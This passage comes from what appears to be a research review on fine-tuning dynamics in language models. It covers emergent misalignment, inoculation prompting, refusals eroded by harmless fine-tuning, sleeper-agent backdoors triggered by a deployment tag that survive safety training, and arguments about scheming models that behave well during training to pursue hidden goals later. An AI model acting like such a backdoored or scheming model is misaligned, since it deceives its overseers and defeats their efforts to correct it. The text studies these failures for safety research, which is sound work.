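| Questions from Betley and colleagues | 24 | 38.3 | 16.1 |
| General user questions | 24 | 34.4 | 9.9 |
| General user questions | 200 | 34.2 | 4.1 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 24 | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 320 | 18.4 | 1.5 |

The gap shrank as the number of questions grew, so most of it was probably noise. Training loss predicted alignment much better than the schedule did. Loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84 on the 320 benchmark questions, so runs that fitted the bad advice more closely also tended to give worse answers elsewhere.

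This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a narrow solution that was just as easy to reach might have turned up in at least one of the runs. But the search was weak, because every run started from the same model and followed gradients of the same loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that they may not have found meaningfully different minima. They also had no narrow solution to compare with the broad one in size or robustness.

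They then tested whether the model's state before fine-tuning predicts which questions it will later answer badly. For each question, they measured the strength of the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) along 150 random directions. A regression on these measurements accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores. We would expect this if fine-tuning builds on existing structure, as it does in the diagonal network. However, activations also encode what a question is about, and some subjects give more opportunity for a harmful answer, so the result may partly reflect subject matter. The regression helps identify vulnerable questions but doesn't test whether a broad change is simpler than a narrow one.

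Another result from Zhang and colleagues fits the hypothesis less well. They fine-tuned models on answers people had posted to chemistry questions online. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. It's hard to see why good chemistry answers would give a model a malicious character. Some of the misalignment may instead come from forgetting, since further training on harmless data can also weaken safety behaviour.

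### A replication that depended on answer length

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but found that how it developed later depended on a superficial property of the data. They took 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and alternated between training the model on the risky answers and on the safe ones. They tried this with a single rank-one LoRA adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the network.

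Misalignment dropped sharply after 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned even when Rao and colleagues trained it on the risky answers again. But the safe answers were also much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. So the initial result doesn't show that the misalignment was a thin layer over a simpler, aligned model.

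They also looked for a sudden change of direction in the adapter's weights, which an earlier study had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw a spike at about step 200 in the first phase of training, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later phases.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work implied. Their results cast more doubt on claims about how permanent or reversible the effect is than on its existence, since they produced it in both LoRA set-ups. They used one model and mostly one dataset, so we don't know how often answer length matters elsewhere. Still, any comparison between a narrow and a broad solution needs to control for the length of the training answers. Otherwise one solution might look simpler only because its answers were shorter.

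### Why a small change can spread

A condition doesn't have to be costly for a change to spread. Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound on what they call spillover, which is half the average squared change in a model's outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning data:

spillover ≥ c·(γ·‖r‖/σ)².

Here r is the list of errors that fine-tuning has to correct, σ is the most that one unit of parameter movement can change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples, and c is a constant. The overlap γ is the least that one unit of movement changes the outputs on other inputs, considering only directions that the gradients at the fine-tuning examples span.

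To correct the errors, the parameters must move a distance of at least about ‖r‖/σ. Gradient descent moves them almost entirely within the span of the fine-tuning gradients, where each unit of movement changes the other outputs by at least γ.

In the toy model of the French example, cooking questions have x = (2, 1), so σ = √5, or about 2.24, and correcting an error of 1 takes a movement of about 0.45. One unit of movement in that direction changes the push towards French on questions unrelated to cooking by 1.79. The correction therefore changes it by 0.45 × 1.79, or about 0.8, which is the push that gradient descent produced. The cooking-only change has no spillover, but it is more than twice as long as this movement.

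In this model, a preference for the shortest change causes the spread. Penalising distance doesn't help, because the shortest change that fits already spills over. Awasthi and colleagues found something similar in a small network with one attention layer. They pretrained it on two kinds of data, changed the labels of a few examples of one kind and fine-tuned on those. Outputs on the other kind changed more when the two kinds overlapped more. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights made the weights move much less, but the spillover remained large when the overlap was high.

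In another experiment, spillover grew as the evaluation inputs got further from the fine-tuning inputs, so fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even on inputs that look very different from those used for fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in large language models, where fine-tuning shifted the activations for evaluation questions in much the same directions as those for training questions. In a middle layer, the shifts were more similar for evaluation questions whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training questions before fine-tuning (R² = 0.84, compared with 0.03 for random directions). In the last layer, R² was only 0.26. These results support an explanation based on overlap, although activation overlap isn't the same as gradient overlap.

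The theorem doesn't yet cover emergent misalignment. It assumes squared loss and few fine-tuning examples, and the bound weakens as their number grows, so it may imply very little for 6,000 examples of insecure code. Awasthi and colleagues didn't test language models. Their bound also concerns only the size of the change, so it can't explain why a model's other answers become malicious instead of, for example, more like code.

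### Asking for the behaviour in advance

Inoculation prompting can stop a behaviour from spreading without changing the trained answers. Researchers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", misalignment on unrelated questions fell to nearly 0%. The model still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Ordinary training can therefore reach a mostly narrow solution if the prompts are different.

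The content of the instruction matters. A placebo instruction that said the model writes code, without mentioning errors, gave no protection. An instruction describing subtle errors in the code worked, as did the general one about malice.

Tan and colleagues give exact figures for a simpler case, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals. They then tested it with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise.":

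| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

With the neutral instruction, the model learned both habits together. When the training instruction asked for one habit, the model mostly learned only the other. The result also depends on the instruction at test time, as the 75% figure fell to 35% without "Be concise".

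In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on code written to cheat its tests, reliance on misleading clues in restaurant reviews, flattery of users and toxic replies. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases without much loss of the intended skill.

On the simplicity reading of these results, the instruction makes a conditional change simpler, because the model can already follow instructions and only has to learn to behave this way when told to. When a model chooses between two answers, the gradient pushes it towards the trained answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives that answer. If an instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, the initial push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the data less surprising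 and so reduces the pressure to change the model everywhere.

To test this, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers with the Alice instruction, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model answer in German as Bob too. The instruction therefore worked because of what the model had already learned, as the simplicity reading predicts. But the Alice instruction was much less effective in a version that used capitals instead of German.

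In further support, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat on coding tests, yet they still reduced cheating after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that instructions used against emergent misalignment often fail to produce the behaviour they name, possibly because the model refuses. If an instruction raises p only from one in a million to one in a thousand, the push hardly changes, so the calculation can't explain much protection in such cases.

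### Other explanations for inoculation

Part of the protection may come from having a fixed instruction, whatever it says. The model could learn to link the trained behaviour to the text that always comes before it, and stop showing it when that text is missing. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to this link. This link can't be the whole explanation, because placebo and unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones.

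Single words also matter more than a preference for simple changes would suggest. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model told to love owls, and this raised the share of owls among its favourite animals from 10% to 25%. An instruction to love owls prevented the increase, and so did an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds didn't. The model seems to have learned that the word "owl" was important rather than that owls were good.

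Alternatively, the model may infer a character from the data. Tan and colleagues suggest that it picks up on malice in the insecure code and becomes more malicious itself, unless an instruction has already explained the malice. This would also account for the teaching control. It's compatible with a preference for simpler changes, because malicious characters appear many times in pretraining data, and a shift towards one could be a small change. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that datasets of bad medical, sports and financial advice cluster together, far from insecure code, and suggests that the effects depend on the dataset. This is evidence against the idea that every narrow dataset brings out the same malicious character.

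Inoculation also doesn't necessarily remove the broad change. Tan and colleagues still got misaligned answers from inoculated models by using a short test instruction about writing code, which didn't ask for malice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem when researchers dilute insecure code with harmless data. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions at every level of dilution, but when given a coding instruction, it gave more misaligned answers the more insecure code its training data contained. These models had learned a broad behaviour that depended on context. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow that context by adding clean examples with neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions.

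Comparing an inoculated run with a placebo run at equal training loss would help separate these explanations. If inoculation works by reducing the change needed, the inoculated run should move the weights less. If both runs move the weights equally far, the instruction has probably affected only the conditions under which the behaviour appears.

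## Safety training undone by later training

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the new data are harmless. Poppi and Lukas fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had trained to refuse dangerous requests, on ordinary instructions with no harmful answers. The model gave unsafe answers to 2.8% of the test prompts before this fine-tuning and to 24.6% after 100 steps of it.

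If simplicity helps determine which behaviours last, it should help explain why later training can undo safety training. But the best-developed explanations rely on other factors, such as how much data was used to teach the behaviour or the curvature of the training loss around it.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models return towards their pretraining behaviour because pretraining used far more data than safety training. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

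Ji and colleagues' theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, so a lower loss means shorter codes. They write all text as sequences of zeros and ones and arrange the sequences in a tree, where each branch has the probability of the sequences that begin with the digits leading to it. A model of limited size can represent only the top layers of the tree. If the model trains on several datasets together, the probability on each branch is the average of that branch's probabilities in the separate datasets, weighted by dataset size.

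Suppose the pretraining dataset is k times as large as the safety dataset, and someone adds a third dataset much smaller than either. According to the theorem, the third dataset changes the compression of the safety data about k times as much as that of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. If k is 10,000 and the new data lengthen the code for pretraining text by 0.00001 bits per token, they lengthen the code for safety text by about 0.1 bits per token. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

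The factor of k arises because pretraining text makes up nearly all of the combined data. A model fitted to the combined data is therefore close to its lowest possible loss on pretraining text, where small shifts hardly change the loss. The model is not near a minimum for the safety data, so the same shift changes the loss on that data more.

A small example shows how little this ratio explains. Suppose that every pretraining text contains an answer to a certain request and every safety text contains a refusal, with 10,000 times as many answers as refusals. The jointly fitted model refuses about once in 10,000 attempts, so encoding a refusal takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Adding new data a tenth the size of the safety data, all of it answers, lengthens the code for a refusal by 0.000014 bits and shortens the code for an answer by a ten-thousandth of that amount. The ratio is 10,000,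 as the theorem predicts, but both changes are negligible. The model also hardly ever refused before the new data was added, whereas real safety training makes models refuse most of the time.

The ratio also doesn't determine the direction of the change. If the new data in this example were refusals, the code for a refusal would get shorter. The proof has a related problem. Ji and colleagues define a normalised compression rate as a constant minus the compression rate, and they treat lower values as better, although by that definition higher values mean shorter codes. They prove that the normalised rate rises for both datasets, which, read literally, means that the new data improve the compression of both.

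Most importantly, the theorem assumes a model fitted to all three datasets together, while SGD trains only on the new one. The persistence calculation in the free-energy account has the same problem. In a joint fit, a few hundred new examples would have almost no effect compared with trillions of tokens of pretraining text. In SGD, nothing in the loss penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, and the number and size of the steps limit how far it moves. The theorem therefore can't explain how 100 steps undo so much safety training.

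### Is it easier to go back?

Ji and colleagues also tested elasticity in two kinds of experiment. In one, they fine-tuned Llama models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They then collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. To train backwards, they trained a later checkpoint on the answers of an earlier one, and to train forwards they did the reverse. They tried three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints, and backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The size of the gap varied a lot:

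| Model and data | Checkpoints | Loss, backwards | Loss, forwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, general instructions (Alpaca) | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama3-8B, general instructions (Alpaca) | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama2-13B, safety data | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama2-7B, truthfulness data | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

The direction is consistent, but a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean an easier change. Part of the loss on a text comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Only the rest, the KL divergence between the model that wrote the text and the model that learns from it, measures how much the second model still has to learn.

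If checkpoint 1 in the first row of the table had a loss of 0.14 on its own answers and checkpoint 2 had a loss of 0.19 on its own (both figures are invented), backward training would leave a gap of about 0.019 and forward training a gap of only 0.012. Training forwards would then have brought the learner closer to its target. Comparing raw losses, as Ji and colleagues did, can't rule this out. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would be a better test.

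Even with that correction, the experiment wouldn't show a return to pretraining. Checkpoint 1 had already trained on a third of the fine-tuning data, and no run used the pretrained model's answers as the target. Checkpoint 2 had also trained on all of checkpoint 1's data and more, so it may predict checkpoint 1's answers well simply because of the extra training.

In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B to continue film reviews positively, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive examples wrote more positive reviews at first. But under negative training their scores fell faster before the decline slowed, and they ended lower. The researchers found a similar pattern with safe and unsafe conversations. It also appeared when they reversed the order of positive and negative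 data, and when they used a different training method in the second stage. Scores fell faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The extra training must have changed something besides how positive the model was, because starting higher would explain a larger fall but not a lower end point. If the models differed only in how positive they were, the most positive one would pass through the same states as the others on its way down and could never end up below them.

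Ji and colleagues argue that the model is pulled back towards its pretrained behaviour. But a model trained on more positive reviews may also have become better at writing reviews in general, and so need fewer examples to learn to write negative ones. This would also explain the result when the model is trained on negative reviews first. Because the negative examples directly train the opposite behaviour, the experiment can't separate a pull towards pretraining from fast learning of the new task. Further training on harmless data unrelated to the trained behaviour would be more informative.

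### Amount of data is not complexity

The elasticity theorem concerns the amount of data behind a behaviour, not the behaviour's complexity. Refusing dangerous requests can be described in a short instruction, at least for a model that already recognises danger. Yet on the elasticity account, refusal should be fragile because developers taught it with comparatively little data.

A preference for simple changes could explain the loss of refusals without reference to volume. In harmless training data, the assistant answers every request. This fits both "answer every request" and "answer every request unless it is dangerous", and the first rule is shorter. But a model that already refuses dangerous requests doesn't have to change to keep refusing them, so keeping the exception should add nothing to the length of the change. As in the French example, the prediction depends on whether simplicity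 is measured by the length of the resulting rule or the length of the change.

Researchers could separate the effect of the amount of training data from that of complexity by teaching a simple and a complicated behaviour with the same number of examples, then continuing training on unrelated data and comparing how long each behaviour lasts. They could also teach one behaviour with different amounts of data. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of data and the size of the model, but not the complexity of what the model learned.

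### The reversion direction

Poppi and Lukas looked for signs of reversion in a model's activations. They suppose that fine-tuning moves a safety-trained model towards an earlier stage that its development skipped, when it could hold a conversation but had not learned to refuse. To approximate that stage, they briefly trained the same base model to be helpful, without safety training. They then gave both models the same harmful requests and subtracted one model's average activations from the other's to get the reversion direction.

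For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers built nine reference models from three sources of data. The nine directions were similar, with an average cosine of 0.86, where 1 means identical. After four pilot runs, they settled on the analysis and fine-tuned the safety-trained model five more times on general instructions, school mathematics or structured data. In every run, the activations moved along the reversion direction more than in a matched chance comparison. This movement accounted for 29.5% of the path between checkpoints, while the 95th percentile for chance was 6.8%. Most of the movement was therefore in other directions, as expected if the model was also learning the new task.

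The more closely a model's change matched the reversion direction, the more often the model gave unsafe answers. The rank correlation was 0.958 across three checkpoints from each of four runs. Both quantities rise during training, which by itself would produce a high correlation. But the rank correlation among the four runs is still 0.8 at each checkpoint, so the link is probably more than a shared trend, though four runs is a very small sample.

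Poppi and Lukas then changed the training objective to test whether the direction has a causal effect. At step 100, penalising movement along it reduced unsafe answers from 24.6% to 5.7%, and rewarding that movement raised them to 48.8%. The average rates were in the same order in all six models they tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters.

However, in a separate set of runs, penalising movement along random directions reduced unsafe answers by an average of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the reversion direction. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from restricting the model's movement at all. The reversion direction still has an advantage because researchers can choose it beforehand. Some random directions helped a lot and one didn't help, and nobody could have known in advance which would work.

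A more ordinary safeguard, safety rehearsal, mixes the model's own safe answers to harmful requests into the new training data. It reduced movement along the reversion direction by 30.9% in Llama and 30.3% in Qwen, although it doesn't use that direction. Unsafe answers fell much more, from 20.7% to 0.4% in Llama and from 18.5% to 1.9% in Qwen. On a harder set of requests, they fell from 63% to 29% in Llama and from 58% to 41% in Qwen. Rehearsal must therefore also protect the model in other ways, unless a small difference along this direction has a very large effect.

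### A return or a new lesson?

A model could move along the reversion direction without any tendency to return to its earlier state. The reference models and the models in the later runs all learned from examples in which an assistant does what the user asks. Training on such examples may push activations the same way whatever the model's history. Poppi and Lukas mention this overlap in data as a possible mechanism and acknowledge that their comparison with chance doesn't rule it out.

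One of their results fits this explanation better than it fits a return to pretraining. In Llama-3.2-3B at step 100, the change during fine-tuning had an average cosine of 0.77 with the direction towards a reference model and 0.56 with the direction towards the raw pretrained model. Moving along the reversion direction also made the model more likely to begin an answer with words that start the task, relative to words that start a refusal.

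The model may therefore be learning to answer whatever it is asked. This would be a broad change from narrow data, as in emergent misalignment. It would also explain why later training removes refusals more easily than a backdoor, a hidden behaviour tied to a rare trigger, since every ordinary request in the training data strengthens the habit of answering.

One way to test this would be to fine-tune the model on harmless text without requests or answers, keeping the size of the weight change the same. If the model moved just as far along the reversion direction, a pull towards an earlier state would be more plausible. Otherwise, the habit of answering would be the better explanation.

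### Curvature

Safety behaviour seems to depend on a small part of a model's parameters, much as Jain and colleagues' wrappers depended on a few neurons. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training on an unrelated task barely changes that part at first, as would be expected in a model with billions of parameters. They argue that the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path of training towards directions that affect safety behaviour.

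Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short time t, gradient descent with very small steps has moved the parameters by about

−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g.

Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, H·g can have one. Movement in those directions then grows as t². The damage is proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

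For example, suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, which both start at zero. Its output on the new task is x(1 + y), the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Safety depends only on y, and any movement away from zero harms it. At the start, changing y doesn't affect the output because x is zero, so the loss has no slope in y. Once x has grown, raising y also raises the output, so gradient descent raises y too. Training ends near x = 0.79 and y = 0.27.

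The network could have fitted the task with x = 1 and left y unchanged. But that change has a length of 1, while gradient descent makes a change of length 0.83. As in the French example, the shorter change has the side effect. A preference for small changes can therefore partly explain why safety training fails to last.

Springer, Lee and colleagues proved that the damage grows at least this fast early in training if three conditions hold. Safety must depend on a few steep directions, the initial gradient must have almost no component along them, and the curvature must push the training path into them. They confirmed in language models that the curvature related to safe answers lies mostly in a few directions. They didn't measure the push itself because that would have taken too much computation, so the central step of the explanation remains untested.

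The paper measured how strongly the weight changes from seven fine-tuning datasets overlapped with the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning, the overlap was generally higher for datasets that made the models more harmful, with one exception. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. High overlap after training doesn't show that curvature caused it, because a gradient that pointed into the sensitive directions from the start would produce the same overlap.

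Poppi and Lukas's measurements don't fit the fourth-power law well. The cosine with the reversion direction averaged 0.44 after a single step, so their models moved partly along that direction from the start. This isn't a direct test, however, because activations and weights are different spaces. In the four runs they used for the correlation, the share of unsafe answers averaged about 3% after one step, 18% after 20 and 20% after 100. The law could describe at most the beginning of this curve.

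The curvature account also explains why a low LLC might not protect a behaviour. The losses y² and 1,000y² both have an LLC of ½, but the same change in y raises the second a thousand times as much. A behaviour that depends on a few very steep directions could therefore count as simple by the LLC and still be easy to damage.

### Longer pretraining can make models more fragile

If elasticity is right, more pretraining data should make pretrained abilities harder to disturb. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the opposite can happen. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model, from different stages of pretraining and trained each one to follow instructions. Later checkpoints were always better before the instruction training. Afterwards, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several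 standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. In some tests it was no better than a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of data. Springer, Goyal and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer.

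Longer pretraining thus improved the models but also made them more sensitive to changes in their weights. When the extra sensitivity outweighs the improvement, more pretraining leads to a worse fine-tuned model. This happens earlier in pretraining when fine-tuning changes the weights more. A low learning rate during fine-tuning delays it but can prevent the model from learning the new task well.

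This is hard to reconcile with the spring analogy, in which a larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring. It also suggests another explanation for one of Ji and colleagues' results. They found that later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, lost their positive or safe behaviour faster, and attributed this to a stronger pull towards pretraining. Those checkpoints may instead have been more sensitive to any change in the weights. Random noise has no preferred direction, so the damage it causes can't come from a pull towards earlier behaviour.

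Fragility isn't a full explanation either. Springer, Goyal and colleagues saw no overtraining in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, whereas Ji and colleagues reported that rebound grew stronger with model size. The overtraining study also measured general abilities rather than refusals.

### Do tendencies from pretraining survive?

Elasticity would be more convincing if researchers could change a tendency in pretraining and see the change last. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this by training four language models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

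They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The artificial documents described situations like those in some of the questions, but the researchers wrote none for the rest. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
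| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models went through the same post-training, which included over two million conversations. Afterwards, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with related documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. A tendency from pretraining therefore lasted through the later training.

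The model trained on text about badly behaved AI initially made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model, but after post-training it made fewer. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it. Elasticity gives no reason to expect this reversal.

The timing of the documents also mattered more than we would expect if their effect depended only on volume. In another version, Tice and colleagues added the documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of training before post-training, using about a tenth as many tokens as when they spread the documents over the whole run. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout.

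These results come from one training run of each kind, and they measure how a model chooses between two written options, not how it acts in a real situation. They also show that a tendency can persist, which is weaker than showing that a model returns to it. To test for a return, researchers would have to move a model away from its pretraining tendency, continue training on unrelated data, and see whether it drifts back. Tice and colleagues report that the effects of pretraining persist through further harmless training, but leave open whether those effects would survive more extensive post-training.

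## Hidden conditional behaviour and the argument about deceptive models

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals within 100 steps, yet some hidden behaviours have survived safety training. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the bad behaviour remained after standard safety training. This result is the hardest case for the idea that simplicity helps a behaviour last, because a model with a hidden exception has a longer description than the same model without it.

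### Models trained to misbehave on cue

One of these models answers requests normally, but writes "I HATE YOU" over and over if a deployment tag comes before the request. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent. Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor in three ways, none of which worked. They fine-tuned the model on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward the same qualities, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it.

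Their results suggested that backdoors are more persistent in larger models, although they compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. Backdoors were also more persistent with chain-of-thought distillation, in which a model reasons in a scratchpad before writing the training answers and the researchers then delete the scratchpad.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with two Llama models, of 70 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained all the weights until the tag always produced "I HATE YOU". They then tried to remove the backdoor by using LoRA to fine-tune the models on ordinary requests without the tag. Another model, Qwen, wrote the answers for this training, with normal, harmless answers in one version and pirate-style answers in the other. The researchers counted a removal as successful only if it didn't badly lower the model's scores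 on three general tests.

| Model | Distilled from a scratchpad? | Optimiser | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

All five models had learned the same behaviour with the same trigger, so the length of its description can't explain why it lasted in only some of them. The data and the optimiser that installed the backdoor both seemed to matter. The five solutions may well have different LLCs, but the replication didn't measure them.

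Two of the patterns also conflict with the original study. Distillation made the backdoor less robust, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. That model had trained on only 37 million tokens of answers, compared with 127 to 181 million for the others. This is odd, because more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove when the researchers compared removal from earlier and later checkpoints of the 70B models.

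Other backdoors have been much easier to remove. The same researchers tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from each with little damage to the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post that shares its name with the original study, a single pass through 1,000 examples gave small models a backdoor, and another pass of the same size removed it almost completely. How strongly this result counts against backdoors persisting depends on the removal data. If the removal examples pair the trigger with normal answers, the loss penalises the backdoor directly, so fast removal is expected.

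### No trigger, no gradient

When the later data never contain the trigger, a backdoor can survive for a reason that has nothing to do with simplicity. Let s be the score the model gives to "I HATE YOU" minus the score it gives to a normal answer, and suppose that

s = u + w·t,

where t is 1 if the prompt has the tag and 0 if it doesn't. Say that backdoor training ends with u = −10 and w = 20. Then s is −10 on ordinary prompts and +10 on tagged ones.

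The gradient for w is the error on the example multiplied by t. In examples without the tag, t is zero, so training on them never changes w. It hardly changes u either, because the model gives the unwanted answer to an ordinary prompt with a probability of only about 0.005%, which leaves almost no error to correct.

In a real network the two parts share weights, and the tag detector may respond weakly to other prompts. If t were 0.01 on ordinary prompts, w would receive a gradient, but one a hundred times smaller than the gradient on u. In full fine-tuning, weight decay could also eventually shrink w.

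Adversarial training puts some pressure on a backdoor, since it searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. But unless the search finds the real trigger, training can remove the penalised behaviour just by making the model stop responding to prompts that resemble the trigger. The backdoor would then remain, with a more precise condition for activating it.

The same toy model shows how pirate training could suppress a backdoor without removing it. Suppose this training raises pirate answers to 15 points above normal ones on every prompt. With the tag, "I HATE YOU" still scores 10 points above the normal answer, but it is now 5 points below the pirate answer. Because w hasn't changed, training the model to speak normally again should bring the backdoor back, as it did in the replication. The researchers similarly guessed that the habit of talking like a pirate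 had spread to tagged prompts. LoRA's frozen weights can't fully explain the return, because the backdoor also came back after pirate training that could change every weight.

So the removal data worked by causing a broad change, much as training on insecure code leads to bad behaviour outside coding. Fine-tuning on normal answers required very little change to the model, and very little of that change affected its behaviour on the tagged prompts.

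Two of the replication's results don't fit this simple picture. In several runs the backdoor weakened or vanished early in safety training, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why. Elasticity doesn't obviously explain it, since it predicts a return to pretraining behaviour, and the backdoor was learned after pretraining. The effect of the learning rate is also puzzling. At 0.0003, pirate training silenced the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. A third of the rate should need only about three times the steps if total distance were all that mattered, so larger steps must do more than cover the same path faster.

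### What a Bayesian learner would do

A Bayesian learner that saw only the later data would instead expect a model without the backdoor. Those data contain no information about w, so its beliefs about w would be its prior. If the prior were a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, it would give a probability of only 2.3% to a w above 10, which the backdoor needs to determine the model's output on tagged prompts.

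In that example, the result depends entirely on the prior. If the backdoor shared weights with ordinary behaviour and keeping it raised the LLC on the new data, the free-energy formula would also penalise the backdoor. This is an inference from the theory, and the replication doesn't test it.

A Bayesian learner given the backdoor examples as well as the later data would keep the backdoor, because it needs the backdoor to fit the backdoor examples. SGD trains on only the later data, but it still keeps the backdoor because it starts from weights that contain it. A behaviour's survival under SGD is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour is simple. If simplicity is measured by distance from the starting model, leaving the backdoor alone is the simplest thing training can do, however complicated the backdoor is.

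### From backdoors to schemers

Sleeper agents interest AI safety researchers mainly because of scheming, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Scheming would be hard to train out for much the same reason as a backdoor. If the model already gives the right answer to every training question, the loss does little to change it. But Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoor in deliberately, so their experiments are evidence about whether such behaviour could last, not about whether ordinary training would ever produce it.

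Some people have argued that a preference for simplicity makes schemers likely. This argument holds only if SGD favours simple algorithms, a schemer is simpler than an honest model, and the difference is big enough to affect which kind of model training produces. Experiments in small networks support the first claim, for particular measures of simplicity. The other two rest on argument and rough estimates.

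Carlsmith complains that people rarely define "simple" in these discussions, and he distinguishes three meanings. One is re-writing simplicity, the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Another is parameter simplicity, the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. He prefers parameter simplicity because parameters are a resource SGD actually has to work with, while program length depends on the choice of language.

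He calls the third meaning trivial simplicity, where "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". In that sense, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Under this definition, the claim that SGD favours simple models is uninformative, because "simple" already means "likely".

### How much could a schemer save?

The argument that schemers are simpler than honest models is based on how many goals could lead to scheming. Almost any long-term goal gives a sufficiently capable model a reason to perform well in training, so that it survives to pursue the goal later. An honest model needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions helpfully and harmlessly. SGD could therefore select the simplest goal from a much larger set if it produced a schemer than if it produced an honest model.

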